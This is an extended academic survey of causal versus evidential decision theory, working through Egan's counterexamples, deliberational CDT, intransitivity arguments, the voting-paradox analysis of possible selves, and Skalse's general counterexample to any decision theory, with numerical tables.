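In *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), James Joyce argues that Egan stops the calculation too early. CDT scores shooting at +2 when Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 0.2. But once she sees that shooting scores higher, she has reason to think that she will shoot, which is evidence that she has the lesion. Joyce holds that she should act only on credences that reflect all the freely available evidence about what her options would cause, including this evidence.

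Write *s* for her credence that she will shoot. Her credence in the lesion is 0.8 if she shoots and 0.1 if she refrains, so overall it is 0.1 + 0.7*s*. Her initial 0.2 therefore means that *s* is 1/7. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, which gives:

U(shoot) = 10 − 40 × (0.1 + 0.7*s*) = 6 − 28*s*

Refraining always scores 0. Mary raises *s* when shooting scores above 0 and lowers it when shooting scores below 0, while the conditional credences of 0.8 and 0.1 stay fixed. Her deliberation might go like this:

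| | Credence that she will shoot | Credence in the lesion | U(shoot) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.143 | 0.20 | +2 |
| She leans towards shooting | 0.30 | 0.31 | −2.4 |
| She leans back | 0.18 | 0.226 | +0.96 |
| She leans towards shooting again | 0.22 | 0.254 | −0.16 |
| She settles | 0.214 | 0.25 | 0 |

When Mary's credence in the lesion reaches 0.25, shooting and refraining score the same, and she has no reason to adjust it further. Skyrms had worked out this kind of deliberation well before Egan wrote. In his terms, Mary's adjustments "seek the good", because she becomes more confident of doing something only when it looks better than what she currently expects from the whole decision. CDT's formula doesn't determine the size of each adjustment. Armendt notes that an agent who adjusts in separate steps may swing back and forth, as Mary does here, but will settle if the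 swings shrink in a suitable way.

Once Mary's credence in the lesion settles at 0.25, CDT permits both shooting and refraining, and she can pick either. Egan wanted a stronger verdict, because he thinks shooting is irrational. Joyce accepts that Mary may rationally choose something she knows she will regret. If she picks shooting, her credence in the lesion jumps to 0.8 and the score for shooting falls to −22. If she can still change her mind, she will deliberate again and return to 0.25. If she can't, it is too late for her to act on the new evidence.

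A defender could say that an arbitrary pick between tied options is not a symptom of the lesion. If so, only a quarter of the people who pick shooting have the lesion, and they do no worse on average than people who refrain. But Egan can stipulate that shooting is a symptom however the shooter comes to choose it. Under that stipulation, most people who pick shooting miss, and Joyce's version of CDT still permits shooting.

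The procedure does well in the popcorn problem. With the earlier numbers, going to the counter scores higher only if the woman's credence that there is popcorn is above 0.4. Her credence starts close to 0, so she leans towards staying. That makes her even more confident that there is no popcorn, and she stays in her seat.

Even with deliberation, CDT does badly in some cases with a safe option. Suppose an agent can take one of two boxes or an envelope that holds $40. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one box, it put $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it tossed a coin to choose which box got the $100. The expected values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more. Deliberation made refraining permissible for Mary, but however long this agent deliberates, CDT never permits her to take the envelope, even though people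 who take a box almost always find it empty.

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argue that cases with this structure are especially difficult for CDT. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that CDT recommends the risky option only if we assume the agent is risk-neutral. If she is evenly undecided between the boxes, each offers her an even chance of $100 or nothing. A risk-averse rule might give the $100 a weight of only a quarter, which makes each box worth $25, so she takes the envelope. Solomon says that causal theorists can either adopt such a rule or argue that risk aversion is irrational and reject the intuition that she should take the envelope. Only the second response leaves orthodox CDT unchanged.

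### Is a rule about when to act a revision?

Joyce says he is only applying CDT correctly. But Frank Arntzenius had proposed a similar procedure in 2008 as a modification of CDT, so calling it an application doesn't settle whether it changes the theory.

Armendt more cautiously agrees that a rational agent must use all her relevant beliefs when she chooses, but he distinguishes this from a duty to keep deliberating until she has better ones. In his view, CDT correctly endorses shooting given Mary's initial beliefs, and refraining once she believes that she is about to shoot. He thinks Egan was wrong to hold CDT to its first endorsement after her beliefs had changed. Armendt also points out that the principle of maximizing expected utility doesn't determine when to act, so settling that requires another principle.

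Joyce's rule therefore adds something to CDT's formula, and it changes the advice: Mary may now do either, whereas before she had to shoot. In that sense it is a revision, although Joyce didn't invent it just to deal with Egan. If Mary could have a free brain scan before deciding, nearly everyone would tell her to look at the result first, and Joyce treats the evidence from her own deliberation in the same way.

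Mary has another reason to keep deliberating. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, says that Paul's case touches on an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence. Mary is initially only 14% confident that she will shoot, which is far too low if she knows that she follows CDT and has just worked out that it recommends shooting. An agent who knows she follows CDT could hardly keep the credences that make trouble for it.

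Joyce's rule has no effect if deliberating has a downside. Suppose Alfred is about to leave and Mary has one second to decide. The rule then allows her to act on her initial credences, and CDT implies that she should shoot. People who think shooting is irrational when she has time to reflect would probably think the same here.

Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, likes Skyrms's account but asks why finding that an option scores higher should make the agent only slightly more confident that she will choose it. He also worries that the result can depend on where she starts. In one of his cases, an agent can open one of two boxes or open neither. Opening neither pays one cent. Both boxes are empty if the predictor expected her to open neither; otherwise, opening either one pays at least a dollar. An agent who starts out nearly certain that she will open neither therefore concludes that the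 cent is the best she can do and settles for it. Schwarz finds this starting point implausible but says it is easy to construct cases with more natural ones.

He is tempted by a different approach that counts states of indecision as options. The agent then always has a ratifiable option, even if it is only to stay undecided, and she can choose the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility given that she chooses it. Unlike the old ratifiability rules, this approach would always give a recommendation, and the recommendation wouldn't depend on a starting point. He isn't entirely convinced, because someone could describe a case in which indecision carries a severe penalty.

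### Do Egan's cases add anything to Newcomb's problem?

A two-boxer thinks the agent should ignore what her choice indicates about a box she can no longer affect. If that is right, it seems Mary should also ignore what shooting indicates about her brain. Although he favours EDT, Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either, and that they add nothing to any existing case against it.

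However, a friend who can see into Newcomb's opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever she sees, while a friend who could see Mary's brain would advise her to shoot only if there was no lesion. So it seems consistent to take both boxes because two-boxing dominates and still think that Mary should refrain.

Ahmed (2012), in *Push the Button*, has an argument against holding both views. He claims that if the common intuition about such a case is right, then preferences in another case must be intransitive, meaning that someone prefers A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. We can produce a violation of this kind by giving Paul a choice of hands. Suppose that people who press the button with their right hand are nearly all psychopaths, while people who press with their left hand, or don't press, are nearly all not. Pressing with the left hand is slightly uncomfortable:

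| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul isn't a psychopath |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press with right hand | −90 | 10 |
| Press with left hand | −91 | 9 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

If Paul has to press and can only choose which hand to use, he faces a small Newcomb problem. Using his right hand is better by 1 whether or not he is a psychopath, so a two-boxer will tell him to use it. If his only options are pressing with his left hand and not pressing, he should press, since he is nearly sure that he isn't a psychopath and neither option suggests otherwise. If his only options are pressing with his right hand and not pressing, he shouldn't press, according to the intuition about Egan's case. Someone who accepts all three verdicts prefers right to left, left to not pressing, and not pressing to right.

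EDT and CDT both avoid this circle. EDT ranks the left hand first and the right hand last, while CDT ranks the right hand first and not pressing last. The circle comes from combining a two-boxer's view of Newcomb's problem with Egan's view of the button. Ahmed thinks violating transitivity is untenable, but Wedgwood and Podgorski both allow such circles. *Push the Button* therefore shows that combining the two views violates transitivity, but this won't persuade people who already accept such circles.

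### Two descriptions of Mary

Cantwell (2010) argues in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* that Egan rejects CDT's evaluation because he is using a description of the situation that is inconsistent with the one behind that evaluation. In Mary's case, CDT's calculation concerns someone who probably doesn't have the lesion, while readers who find shooting absurd may be imagining someone who is about to shoot and so probably has it. These descriptions are inconsistent because Mary can't be both 20% and 80% confident that she has the lesion.

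But the original story contains both figures without contradiction, because 0.8 is Mary's credence *given that she shoots*. EDT uses that figure without assuming that she will shoot. A critic who thinks Mary should refrain because of her conditional credence hasn't changed the description. Insisting that the critic has changed it assumes that only the unconditional credence matters to the choice, which is what the two sides disagree about.

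Cantwell thinks a problem remains, because CDT can still recommend an unratifiable act, which makes it hard for the agent to keep her intention. He suggests treating decision theory as a theory of rational decision making rather than of rational acts. In some cases, he argues, an agent can bring herself to perform the best act only if she updates her beliefs by *imaging* instead of conditioning. Conditioning on shooting raises Mary's credence in the lesion to 0.8. Imaging on shooting moves the probability of each possibility to the most similar possibility in which she shoots. Since shooting doesn't cause the lesion, her credence would stay at 0.2 and she could shoot. This would leave CDT's formula unchanged, but it would change how Mary learns from evidence, and she would have to disregard good evidence that she is about to miss.

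### Accepting the verdict

One can also agree that CDT tells Paul to press the button and say that he should. In *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, Williamson defends this view. He holds that the intuition against pressing is unreliable and that CDT stands "without need for modification, restriction, or rejection".

This position is consistent with the logic of counterexamples. Mizrahi's *Don't Believe the Hype* points out that a clash with intuition shows only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false. The crucial assumption is that judging hypothetical cases is a good way to find the truth about the subject. But a causal theorist can't reject that assumption completely without losing the smoking lesion argument, which persuaded many people to give up EDT and relies on the same method. She needs a reason to distrust the judgement about Paul that doesn't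 also apply to the judgement about Susan.

Armendt suggests that readers follow Mary's deliberation for one step, notice that a preference for shooting is a sign of the lesion, and then judge shooting by the credences she would have at that point. Taking the same step with Susan doesn't change their judgement, because smoking is better for her with or without the lesion. So the explanation distinguishes the two cases in the same way that people's judgements do.

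Armendt's explanation of the judgement about Mary doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken. Ichikawa argues in *Explaining Away Intuitions* that many philosophers underestimate how hard it is to explain an intuition away, although he also thinks they exaggerate how important it is to do so. Evidential theorists will agree that people think shooting is irrational because it is evidence of the lesion, and will add that people are right to think so. To show that the judgement is mistaken, the causal theorist needs a separate argument that this evidence shouldn't affect the choice.

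MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, explains the intuitions without treating either as an error. He proposes that a rational agent who is unsure which decision theory is true should take that uncertainty into account, for example by weighing how much is at stake under each theory. On the earlier numbers, CDT favours smoking by 10 and EDT favours abstaining by 25, so Susan should smoke if her credence in CDT is above 25/35, or about 71%. CDT favours shooting by 2 and EDT favours refraining by 22, so Mary should shoot only if her credence in CDT is above 22/24, or about 92%. Someone who is 80% confident in CDT will therefore think that Susan should smoke and that Mary should refrain.

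MacAskill concludes that this kind of uncertainty makes sense of the apparently conflicting intuitions and provides new arguments for the causal approach. The calculation assumes that we can compare a difference of 10 under one theory with a difference of 25 under the other, and it isn't obvious that we can. It also adds a rule for how agents should choose when they are unsure which decision theory is correct. CDT is still one of the theories they consider, but it no longer determines on its own what Mary should do.

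### How philosophers divide over Newcomb's problem

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show how 1,071 philosophers answered a question about Newcomb's problem in 2020. About 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, 39% two-boxing, and 31% gave some other answer. The figures exclude another 714 people who skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it.

Specialists agree with each other more. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one, or roughly 35 people against 10. Their greater familiarity with the arguments may have led them to the right answer. But people who find causal arguments convincing may also be more likely to take up the subject, and we can't tell from the percentages which explanation is correct.

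Neither answer to Newcomb's problem had a majority among the philosophers who responded to the survey, so if a theory's supporters cite its answer as evidence for it, a large part of their audience will think that answer is wrong. *What Good are Counterexamples?* (Weatherson 2003) defines a counterexample as a possible case in which *most people* have an intuition that conflicts with the theory. The survey gives no reason to count Newcomb's problem as a counterexample, in this sense, to either theory.

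The survey evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the survey asked philosophers what they accepted, and Weatherson distinguishes how a case seems to someone from what they believe about it. A two-boxer may still feel the attraction of one-boxing, just as a utilitarian may feel that punishing an innocent person is wrong and yet think it is right in some rare case.

### How much a counterexample should count

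Weatherson's example comes from the theory of knowledge. Suppose someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but most philosophers deny that she *knows* what time it is. Cases like this, called Gettier cases, persuaded nearly all philosophers that knowledge is not justified true belief. Weatherson thinks they were persuaded too quickly. We know that intuitions about probability and morality can mislead us, and perhaps the intuition about the clock does too.

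Robert Cummins points out that Galileo could test his telescope by looking at distant mountains through it and then comparing what he saw with a closer look. There seems to be no similar way to test intuitions. One might try to test intuitions about choice by looking at how much people who act on them earn, but two-boxers reject that test.

Weatherson still gives intuitions weight, since a theory that conflicts with nearly all of them is false. He proposes judging a theory by a combination of four things: how well it fits intuitions about cases, whether its general consequences are acceptable, whether it uses theoretically significant concepts, and how simple it is. A counterexample counts against a theory but needn't refute it. It counts for less if the intuition is weak, the case is obscure or fantastic, or there is a good explanation of why people would misjudge it.

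Weatherson uses prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people in fact make decisions, to show how the other criteria can outweigh intuition. If we treated it as an account of *good* decisions, which they never intended, it would match our intuitions in more cases than orthodox theory does. But its recommendations depend on which outcome counts as the neutral point, and describing the same choice differently can change that point. Weatherson thinks this would be unacceptable in a theory of good decisions.

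Benchmark theory has a similar weakness, because its advice to Mary can depend on how many identical guns she owns. Lexical ratificationism has a two-stage rule, so one could object that it is too complicated. Weatherson distrusts an intuition when respecting it would mean replacing a simple and largely successful theory with a complicated and disjunctive one. By that standard, a causal theorist has some reason to keep CDT and accept an awkward verdict about Mary, especially since a lesion that causes both attempted murder and bad aim is fairly far-fetched.

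The same reasoning protects a theory much less when the intuition is strong. Schwarz objects, for instance, that benchmark theory's formula favours the green button. That choice is wrong according to both EDT and CDT, so his objection doesn't rely on a judgement that divides philosophers evenly.

An evidentialist can also use Weatherson's argument, because EDT has a single formula and needs no causal notions. If a causal theorist may set aside the intuition about Mary for the sake of a simple theory, an evidentialist may do the same with the intuition about Susan. The evidentialist would then say that Susan should give up smoking, and that the many philosophers who abandoned EDT over this case gave the case too much weight.

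## Why does the sequence of revisions not end?

An evidentialist can stop revising by accepting that Susan should give up smoking, and a causal theorist can stop by accepting that Mary should shoot. Most people who proposed new theories wanted to avoid such verdicts, but each new rule turned out to give unwelcome verdicts of its own, partly because revisions often leave the cause of the problem in place. There are also proofs that no decision theory can have every property people want.

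### Faults that survive the repair

Lexical ratificationism repairs Jeffrey's rule by adding a fallback for cases where no option is ratifiable. If Gupta's smoker had to choose between cigars and cigarettes, the fallback would apply, and he could smoke either. If he can also give up smoking, that option is ratifiable, so the rule requires him to choose it despite its much lower payoff. The repaired rule still discards an option just because another would look better once he had chosen it. The fallback prevents this only when no option is ratifiable, so adding a ratifiable option brings the problem back.

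Benchmark theory has a similar history. Wedgwood kept the conditional probabilities that lead EDT to the wrong answer about Susan and changed only the values they are multiplied by. An option can therefore still get credit for what it indicates about the state, which is how adding the pill reversed the theory's advice to Mary. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* uses an extra option in the same way to reverse the theory's advice about the psychopath button.

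UDT 1.0 is the clearest example among the theories from LessWrong. Dai's agent no longer updated on the coin, but it still picked the output for one input at a time. This did no harm in counterfactual mugging, where only one input calls for a decision. The case of the two rooms exposed the problem because it has a second such input.

CDT agents that rewrite themselves also keep their old fault. The theory they would adopt is called "Son-of-CDT", and a comment on *Can you control the past* points out that it still neglects correlations that existed before the agent modified itself. If the predictor scanned the agent yesterday, nothing the agent does today can affect the prediction, so CDT gives it no reason to become a one-boxer in that case. An agent that avoids two-boxing only when the scan happens after it modifies itself is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks two-boxing is a mistake.

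Even a theory that gives the desired verdict may do so for a reason its supporters don't share. Schwarz describes students who favoured one-boxing because committing to it would make the predictor likely to put the million in the box. After some discussion, many of them agreed that this reasoning also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. Their reason for one-boxing differed from EDT's all along, but the two reasons lead to different choices only when the agent can see the money.

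In principle, people could avoid all of these failures by identifying the feature that a case exploits and checking whether the new rule still has it. UDT 1.1 does remove the fault that UDT 1.0 showed in the two rooms. But a new counterexample can also exploit something that nobody was trying to repair. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* responds to examples of Ahmed's that favour EDT, which raise the question of how to choose when earlier facts may already have determined the choice. Better repairs of the older theories wouldn't necessarily have prevented that difficulty. Kment proposes judging an option by how probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is.

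### The agent's possible selves as voters

Briggs argues in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* that it is no accident that EDT, CDT and benchmark theory all have counterexamples. Briggs treats a decision as an election in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option she might choose. On this view, the problem cases in decision theory have the same structure as voting paradoxes, which show that no voting rule can do everything we want.

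Take Mary. Her two possible selves have different credences in the lesion, so they disagree about the causal expected utility of shooting:

| | Rating of shooting | Rating of refraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mary after deciding to shoot | −22 | 0 |
| Mary after deciding to refrain | +6 | 0 |

EDT uses only each self's rating of the option she has chosen, so it compares −22 with 0. CDT averages each column, weighting each self by Mary's present credence that she will make that choice. On the earlier numbers, these weights are 1/7 for shooting and 6/7 for refraining, so shooting scores

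(1/7) × (−22) + (6/7) × 6 = +2

Benchmark theory takes each self's rating of her own option and subtracts the average of all her ratings, which gives −11 for shooting and −3 for refraining. So the three theories combine the same ratings in different ways.

One way to make the conflict precise is to look for a rule that ranks all the options from best to worst and meets two conditions:

- *Unanimity:* if every possible self rates A above B, the rule ranks A above B.
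- *Pairs:* how the rule ranks A against B depends only on how the self who chose A and the self who chose B rate A and B.

Unanimity is hard to give up for anyone persuaded by the friend who can see into Newcomb's opaque box. If the agent will think A better than B whatever she does, it seems perverse to rank B higher. The pairs condition rules out the trouble with Mary's pill. An old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser illustrates its appeal. A man in a restaurant prefers steak to chicken, but switches to chicken when the waiter adds that there is also fish.

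The following case shows that no rule can meet both conditions. An infallible predictor has filled three boxes, of which the agent may take one:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take A | $50 | $100 | $0 |
| Take B | $0 | $50 | $100 |
| Take C | $100 | $0 | $50 |

An agent who has chosen A is certain that the predictor expected A, so the first column gives her ratings of the three boxes. The other two columns give her ratings if she has chosen B or C instead.

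Suppose first that only A and B are available, so only the self who chose A and the self who chose B have a vote. The self who chose A rates A at 50 and B at 0, and the self who chose B rates A at 100 and B at 50. Both rate A higher, so by unanimity the rule ranks A above B.

If C is also available, the self who chose C rates B above A, so the selves are no longer unanimous. But under the pairs condition, her opinion about A and B makes no difference, and the other two selves rate A and B as before. So the rule must still rank A above B.

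The same argument applies to the other pairs. The self who chose B and the self who chose C both rate B above C, and the self who chose C and the self who chose A both rate C above A. The rule must therefore rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which no ranking from best to worst can do. Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle.

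EDT meets the pairs condition because it compares A and B using only each self's rating of her own option. It violates unanimity in Newcomb's problem, where both possible selves rate two-boxing $1,000 higher but EDT ranks one-boxing first.

CDT satisfies unanimity, because if every self rates A above B, then A also has the higher average, however we weight the selves. But CDT violates the pairs condition. Suppose the agent facing the three boxes is 80% confident that she will take C and 10% confident that she will take each of the others. CDT then scores A at 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 and B at 0.1 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 85. It ranks B above A because of the self who takes C rather than either of them.

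Benchmark theory breaks both conditions. The pill changed its ranking of shooting and refraining, although neither of the selves who chose those options had changed her rating of them. In Schwarz's case of the twin and the coloured buttons, every self rates pressing neither button above pressing green, yet the formula ranks green first. Wedgwood's exclusion rule removes green, but adding a one-in-a-million state stops the rule from doing so, as it did with the pill, and every self still rates green below pressing neither button.

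### Would stronger preferences settle the vote?

Many voting paradoxes arise because voters can only rank the candidates. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, for instance, applies to rankings. If voters can also report how strongly they prefer each candidate, and we can compare these strengths across voters, we can add up their scores. The agent's possible selves seem well suited to this method because they are the same person and differ only in what they believe about the world.

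Adding up the possible selves' ratings satisfies unanimity but breaks the pairs condition. Unlike a new candidate in an ordinary election, a new option adds a voter, because it brings a new possible self. When the man hiding from Death gained the option of going to Babylon, he also gained a possible self with opinions about Aleppo and Damascus, and that self's ratings reversed the order of those two cities.

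The proof also does not assume that the rule ignores strength of preference. The pairs condition allows the rule to use the exact ratings, and the contradiction depends only on which option each self rates higher. Raising every $100 in the table to $1 million would not change the argument.

Someone could instead give up the requirement of a single ranking, as tournament decision theory does. In the case of the three boxes, its pairwise comparisons form a cycle, so it permits taking any box. This is sensible because the boxes are symmetrical and each choice pays $50. Its comparisons also satisfy unanimity, but in the case of the buttons it permits pressing green, which every self rates below pressing neither.

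### When the voters agree

The conflict disappears if choosing an option gives the agent no new evidence about the states, because her possible selves then have the same credences and the same ratings. Once Susan has noticed her craving, both possible selves rate smoking at −30 and abstaining at −40. EDT uses those ratings directly, CDT averages identical numbers, and benchmark theory subtracts the same average from both ratings, so all three recommend smoking.

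This is why Briggs thinks the tickle defence shows that the theories do everything we want in a wide range of situations. On this view, most decisions are like elections in which all voters have the same preferences, so any plausible rule gives the same result.

The conflict between EDT and CDT goes away only if the possible selves agree about the probabilities of the states as well as the order of the options. In Newcomb's problem, both selves rate two-boxing above one-boxing, but EDT still disagrees with CDT. The selves value each option differently. The self who took one box rates one-boxing at $990,000, while the self who took both boxes rates two-boxing at only $11,000.

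The selves won't agree if an act remains evidence about a state even after the agent has taken account of her own beliefs and desires, and Egan can stipulate that this happens in Mary's case. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the selves can share a mistaken belief. After deliberating long enough in the way Eells describes, the woman in the cinema is sure that there is popcorn whether she goes or stays. Going to the counter is then the right choice under every theory, but there is no popcorn there.

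The voting argument explains why revisions to EDT and CDT keep losing something people valued, but no one has to keep revising. An evidentialist can reject unanimity because she thinks a self's opinion should count only for the option that self has taken. A causal theorist can reject the pairs condition because she thinks the agent should use her present credences, including those about what she will do. Only people who want both conditions and a complete ranking are looking for a theory that can't exist.

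It also explains less about the theories from LessWrong. FDT breaks unanimity by recommending one-boxing, and two-boxers object to it for that reason. But UDT 1.0 fails in the two rooms because the copies fail to coordinate even though they share a goal, not because votes change after a choice.

### A problem made to order for each theory

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a method for constructing a counterexample to any decision theory. Suppose someone claims that followers of theory X do at least as well as everyone else in every fair problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either but not both. The opaque box contains $2,000 if X forbids taking it, and is otherwise empty. The agent knows all this.

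Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. That excludes Jeffrey's ratifiability rule but not lexical ratificationism. There are then three possibilities:

| X permits | Opaque box contains | Followers of X get | The other theory, Y, recommends | Followers of Y get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
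| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |

When X permits only one box, a follower of a theory Y that recommends the other box earns $1,000 more. When X permits both, the opaque box is empty, and following X doesn't guarantee doing as well as a follower of Y. A follower of X may take the transparent box and do as well as anyone, but X also permits her to take the empty one. If X allows her to take the opaque box with probability *p* and she does so, she averages $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is less than $1,000 unless *p* is 0.

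EDT shows how a theory can end up in the top row. Suppose an agent is sure that she will do only what EDT permits, but hasn't yet worked out what that is. If she took the opaque box, she would learn that EDT permits taking it and that it is therefore empty. So she values the opaque box at $0 and the transparent box at $1,000. EDT therefore forbids taking the opaque box, so it contains $2,000, which she doesn't take.

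CDT has no consistent verdict for an agent who can work out everything it implies. If CDT forbids taking the opaque box, she knows that the box contains $2,000, so CDT should recommend taking it. If CDT permits taking the box, she knows that it is empty, so CDT should forbid taking it. This inconsistency is a different fault from a poor payoff, and it conflicts with Skalse's assumption that there is always a permissible option.

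An agent who can't work this out might think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. CDT then values each box at 1,000 and permits her to take either. Some theories' recommendations depend on the agent's initial beliefs, so Skalse lets the opaque box's contents depend on what the theory permits an agent *with those beliefs* to do. CDT permits this agent to take the opaque box, so the box is empty, and she is in the bottom row of the table.

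### Patching the theory

A supporter of X could add an exception. Let X+ be the theory that agrees with X everywhere except in X's own problem, where X+ recommends whichever box contains more. If X permits only the transparent box there, a follower of X+ takes the opaque box and gets $2,000.

Skalse can now build a problem for X+, in which the opaque box contains $2,000 only if X+ forbids taking it. The exception doesn't apply, because it covers a problem whose contents depend on X. One of the three rows in the table must therefore be true of X+, and some other theory does better. We could go on to write X++, but it would have its own problem too. (In Skalse's discussion, the exception recommends an opaque box that he takes to be full, although by his own rule it would be empty. The argument works with any patch, so this slip doesn't affect it.)

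A more general exception won't end the series of revisions. Suppose a theory includes the clause "in any problem of this kind, including my own, permit only the box that contains more". In the theory's own problem, the opaque box contains more exactly when the theory forbids taking it, so the clause requires the theory to permit the opaque box exactly when it forbids it. The theory therefore has no consistent verdict, just like CDT for the agent who can work everything out.

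### Is the problem unfair?

X's supporters might refuse to count a problem designed to make X do badly. Skalse replies that they need a principle for excluding it. The agent can win, since a better box is available and followers of Y take it. The problem is also fair by the usual definition, since it doesn't reward or punish people for the theory they hold. Whoever fills the boxes needn't know which theory the agent follows, and what she gets depends only on which box she takes.

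To exclude this problem as unfair, a rule against mentioning any theory's verdicts would have to restrict what agents may know. What X permits is a fixed fact, so the money is either in the opaque box or not, and someone could describe the boxes completely without mentioning X. The problem is difficult for X because of what the agent knows about how the money got there. Such a rule might also exclude versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows which theory the agent follows and predicts her choice by working out that theory's verdict.

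As Skalse points out, followers of X and Y face boxes with the same contents, and taking a given box has the same consequences for both. So causal theorists can't reply, as Joyce does about Newcomb's problem, that the richer agents had better options to begin with. The person filling the boxes needs only to work out X's verdict, not predict the agent's choice. Working out the verdict must be possible if anyone is to follow X.

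### Are followers of different theories in the same situation?

Followers of X and Y may still differ in what they believe, and someone could argue that they therefore aren't facing the same decision. To assess this reply, Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

- They are *physically equivalent* if they have the same possible states and actions, the actions have the same consequences, and corresponding outcomes have the same utilities.
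- They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents make identical observations before choosing.
- They are *epistemically equivalent* if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Agents in physically equivalent situations usually have the same experiences, and agents who have observed the same things usually have the same beliefs. Here the followers of X and Y are in physically and experientially equivalent situations, but their beliefs may differ, so their situations may not be epistemically equivalent. If they know which theories they follow, taking the opaque box can be evidence about X's verdict for a follower of X but not for a follower of Y. If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, Skalse's argument fails, because followers of X and Y never face the same problem.

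This reply has consequences for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. An agent who knows that she follows EDT can predict that she will take one box, so she is 99% confident that the million is there. An agent who knows that she follows CDT can predict that she will take both, so she is only 1% confident. They wouldn't be facing the same problem either, so comparing their earnings wouldn't show which theory does better in a single problem. They could face the same problem if they were unable to predict their own choices, but it would be odd if we could use Newcomb's problem to compare theories only for people who don't know what they will do.

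The requirement of identical beliefs also looks too strict. Two people who know that they follow different theories assign different probabilities to "I follow X", so under this requirement they could never face the same problem, even when choosing between two transparent boxes. A defender could require agreement only about propositions that affect the payoffs. But followers of X and Y who have both worked out X's verdict agree about those propositions, because they know what is in the opaque box. If X permits only the transparent box, its followers turn down $2,000 that they know is there, and the defender can no longer reply that followers of Y face a different problem.

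### Can X be right and still earn less?

Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins, so the best choice given what someone knows need not be the one that earns the most. Skalse notes that this point doesn't apply directly to the boxes in his example, because the agent's information logically implies what is in them.

But X's supporters could say that X was right to permit only the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000, and they would have got nothing if X had recommended the opaque box, because that box would then have been empty. On this view, X's recommendation was the best possible, and Y's followers benefit from a verdict that applies to other people.

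Functional decision theorists should like this defence, since they evaluate options in the same way. It is awkward for a causal theorist, because supposing that her theory had a different verdict doesn't change what is inside the boxes once they are full or empty, and she rejects similar reasoning when a one-boxer uses it. The defence also faces the problem of logical counterfactuals, because X's verdict is a mathematical fact.

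Skalse adds that even if followers of X are right to take the transparent box, we presumably wouldn't want to say that followers of Y are wrong to take the opaque box and leave with $2,000. The rational choice in the same situation would then depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of this and suspects that it amounts to saying that followers of X and followers of Y face different problems.

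### Failing somewhere and failing everywhere

Skalse's argument is strong against the claim that some theory is never outperformed in a fair problem. It doesn't explain why the actual revisions happened, because Egan, Gupta and Dai didn't construct their cases by filling boxes according to a theory's verdict. Most of the complaints that led to new theories also concerned verdicts that seemed wrong, and a payoff of $1,000 instead of $2,000 doesn't by itself show that a verdict is wrong. The recipe does guarantee that anyone who insists on the highest payoff in every case will always have something to object to.

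For every theory there is a problem in which some other theory does better, but it doesn't follow that there is a problem in which every theory does badly. Y does well in X's problem and has difficulty in a different one. X+ improves on X, at least in problems where the payoff depends only on the option the agent takes there. Followers of X+ do at least as well as followers of X in all of these problems, and better in some. The series of patches never ends, but every patch that changes a losing choice is an improvement.

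The voting argument doesn't imply that all theories are equally good either. A rule that always recommends the option with the *lowest* causal expected utility can't meet both of the conditions on rankings, and neither can CDT. But when all the agent's possible selves agree that A is better than B, CDT ranks A above B, while this rule ranks B above A. The rule recommends that the student not study, and it recommends the $1,000 box over a transparent box containing $2,000. EDT also violates unanimity, but only in some of the cases where choosing an option is evidence about a state that the option doesn't cause.

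## How can rival theories be compared on the same cases?

Every theory discussed so far gives an unwelcome verdict in some case, so the choice between them depends partly on which cases each one gets wrong. Applying them all to the same list of cases would help show this, but a short story about boxes or lesions rarely contains everything that each theory's formula needs. Authors fill the gaps differently, so two verdicts that seem to conflict may be about different problems.

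### What a story leaves open

EDT's recommendation in a familiar case can depend on the numbers. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2013) replaces the smoking lesion with toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that may make people fonder of cats. Let *s* be the utility of adoring cats and *B* the disutility of the symptoms. EDT recommends adoring cats if and only if *s*/*B* is greater than the probability of symptoms if you adore cats minus the probability if you don't. In Susan's case, smoking has a utility of 10, cancer has a disutility of 100, and her probability of cancer is 0.4 if she smokes and 0.05 if she doesn't. EDT recommends abstaining because 10/100 = 0.1 is less than 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. If she enjoyed smoking four times as much, the ratio would be 0.4 and EDT would recommend smoking.

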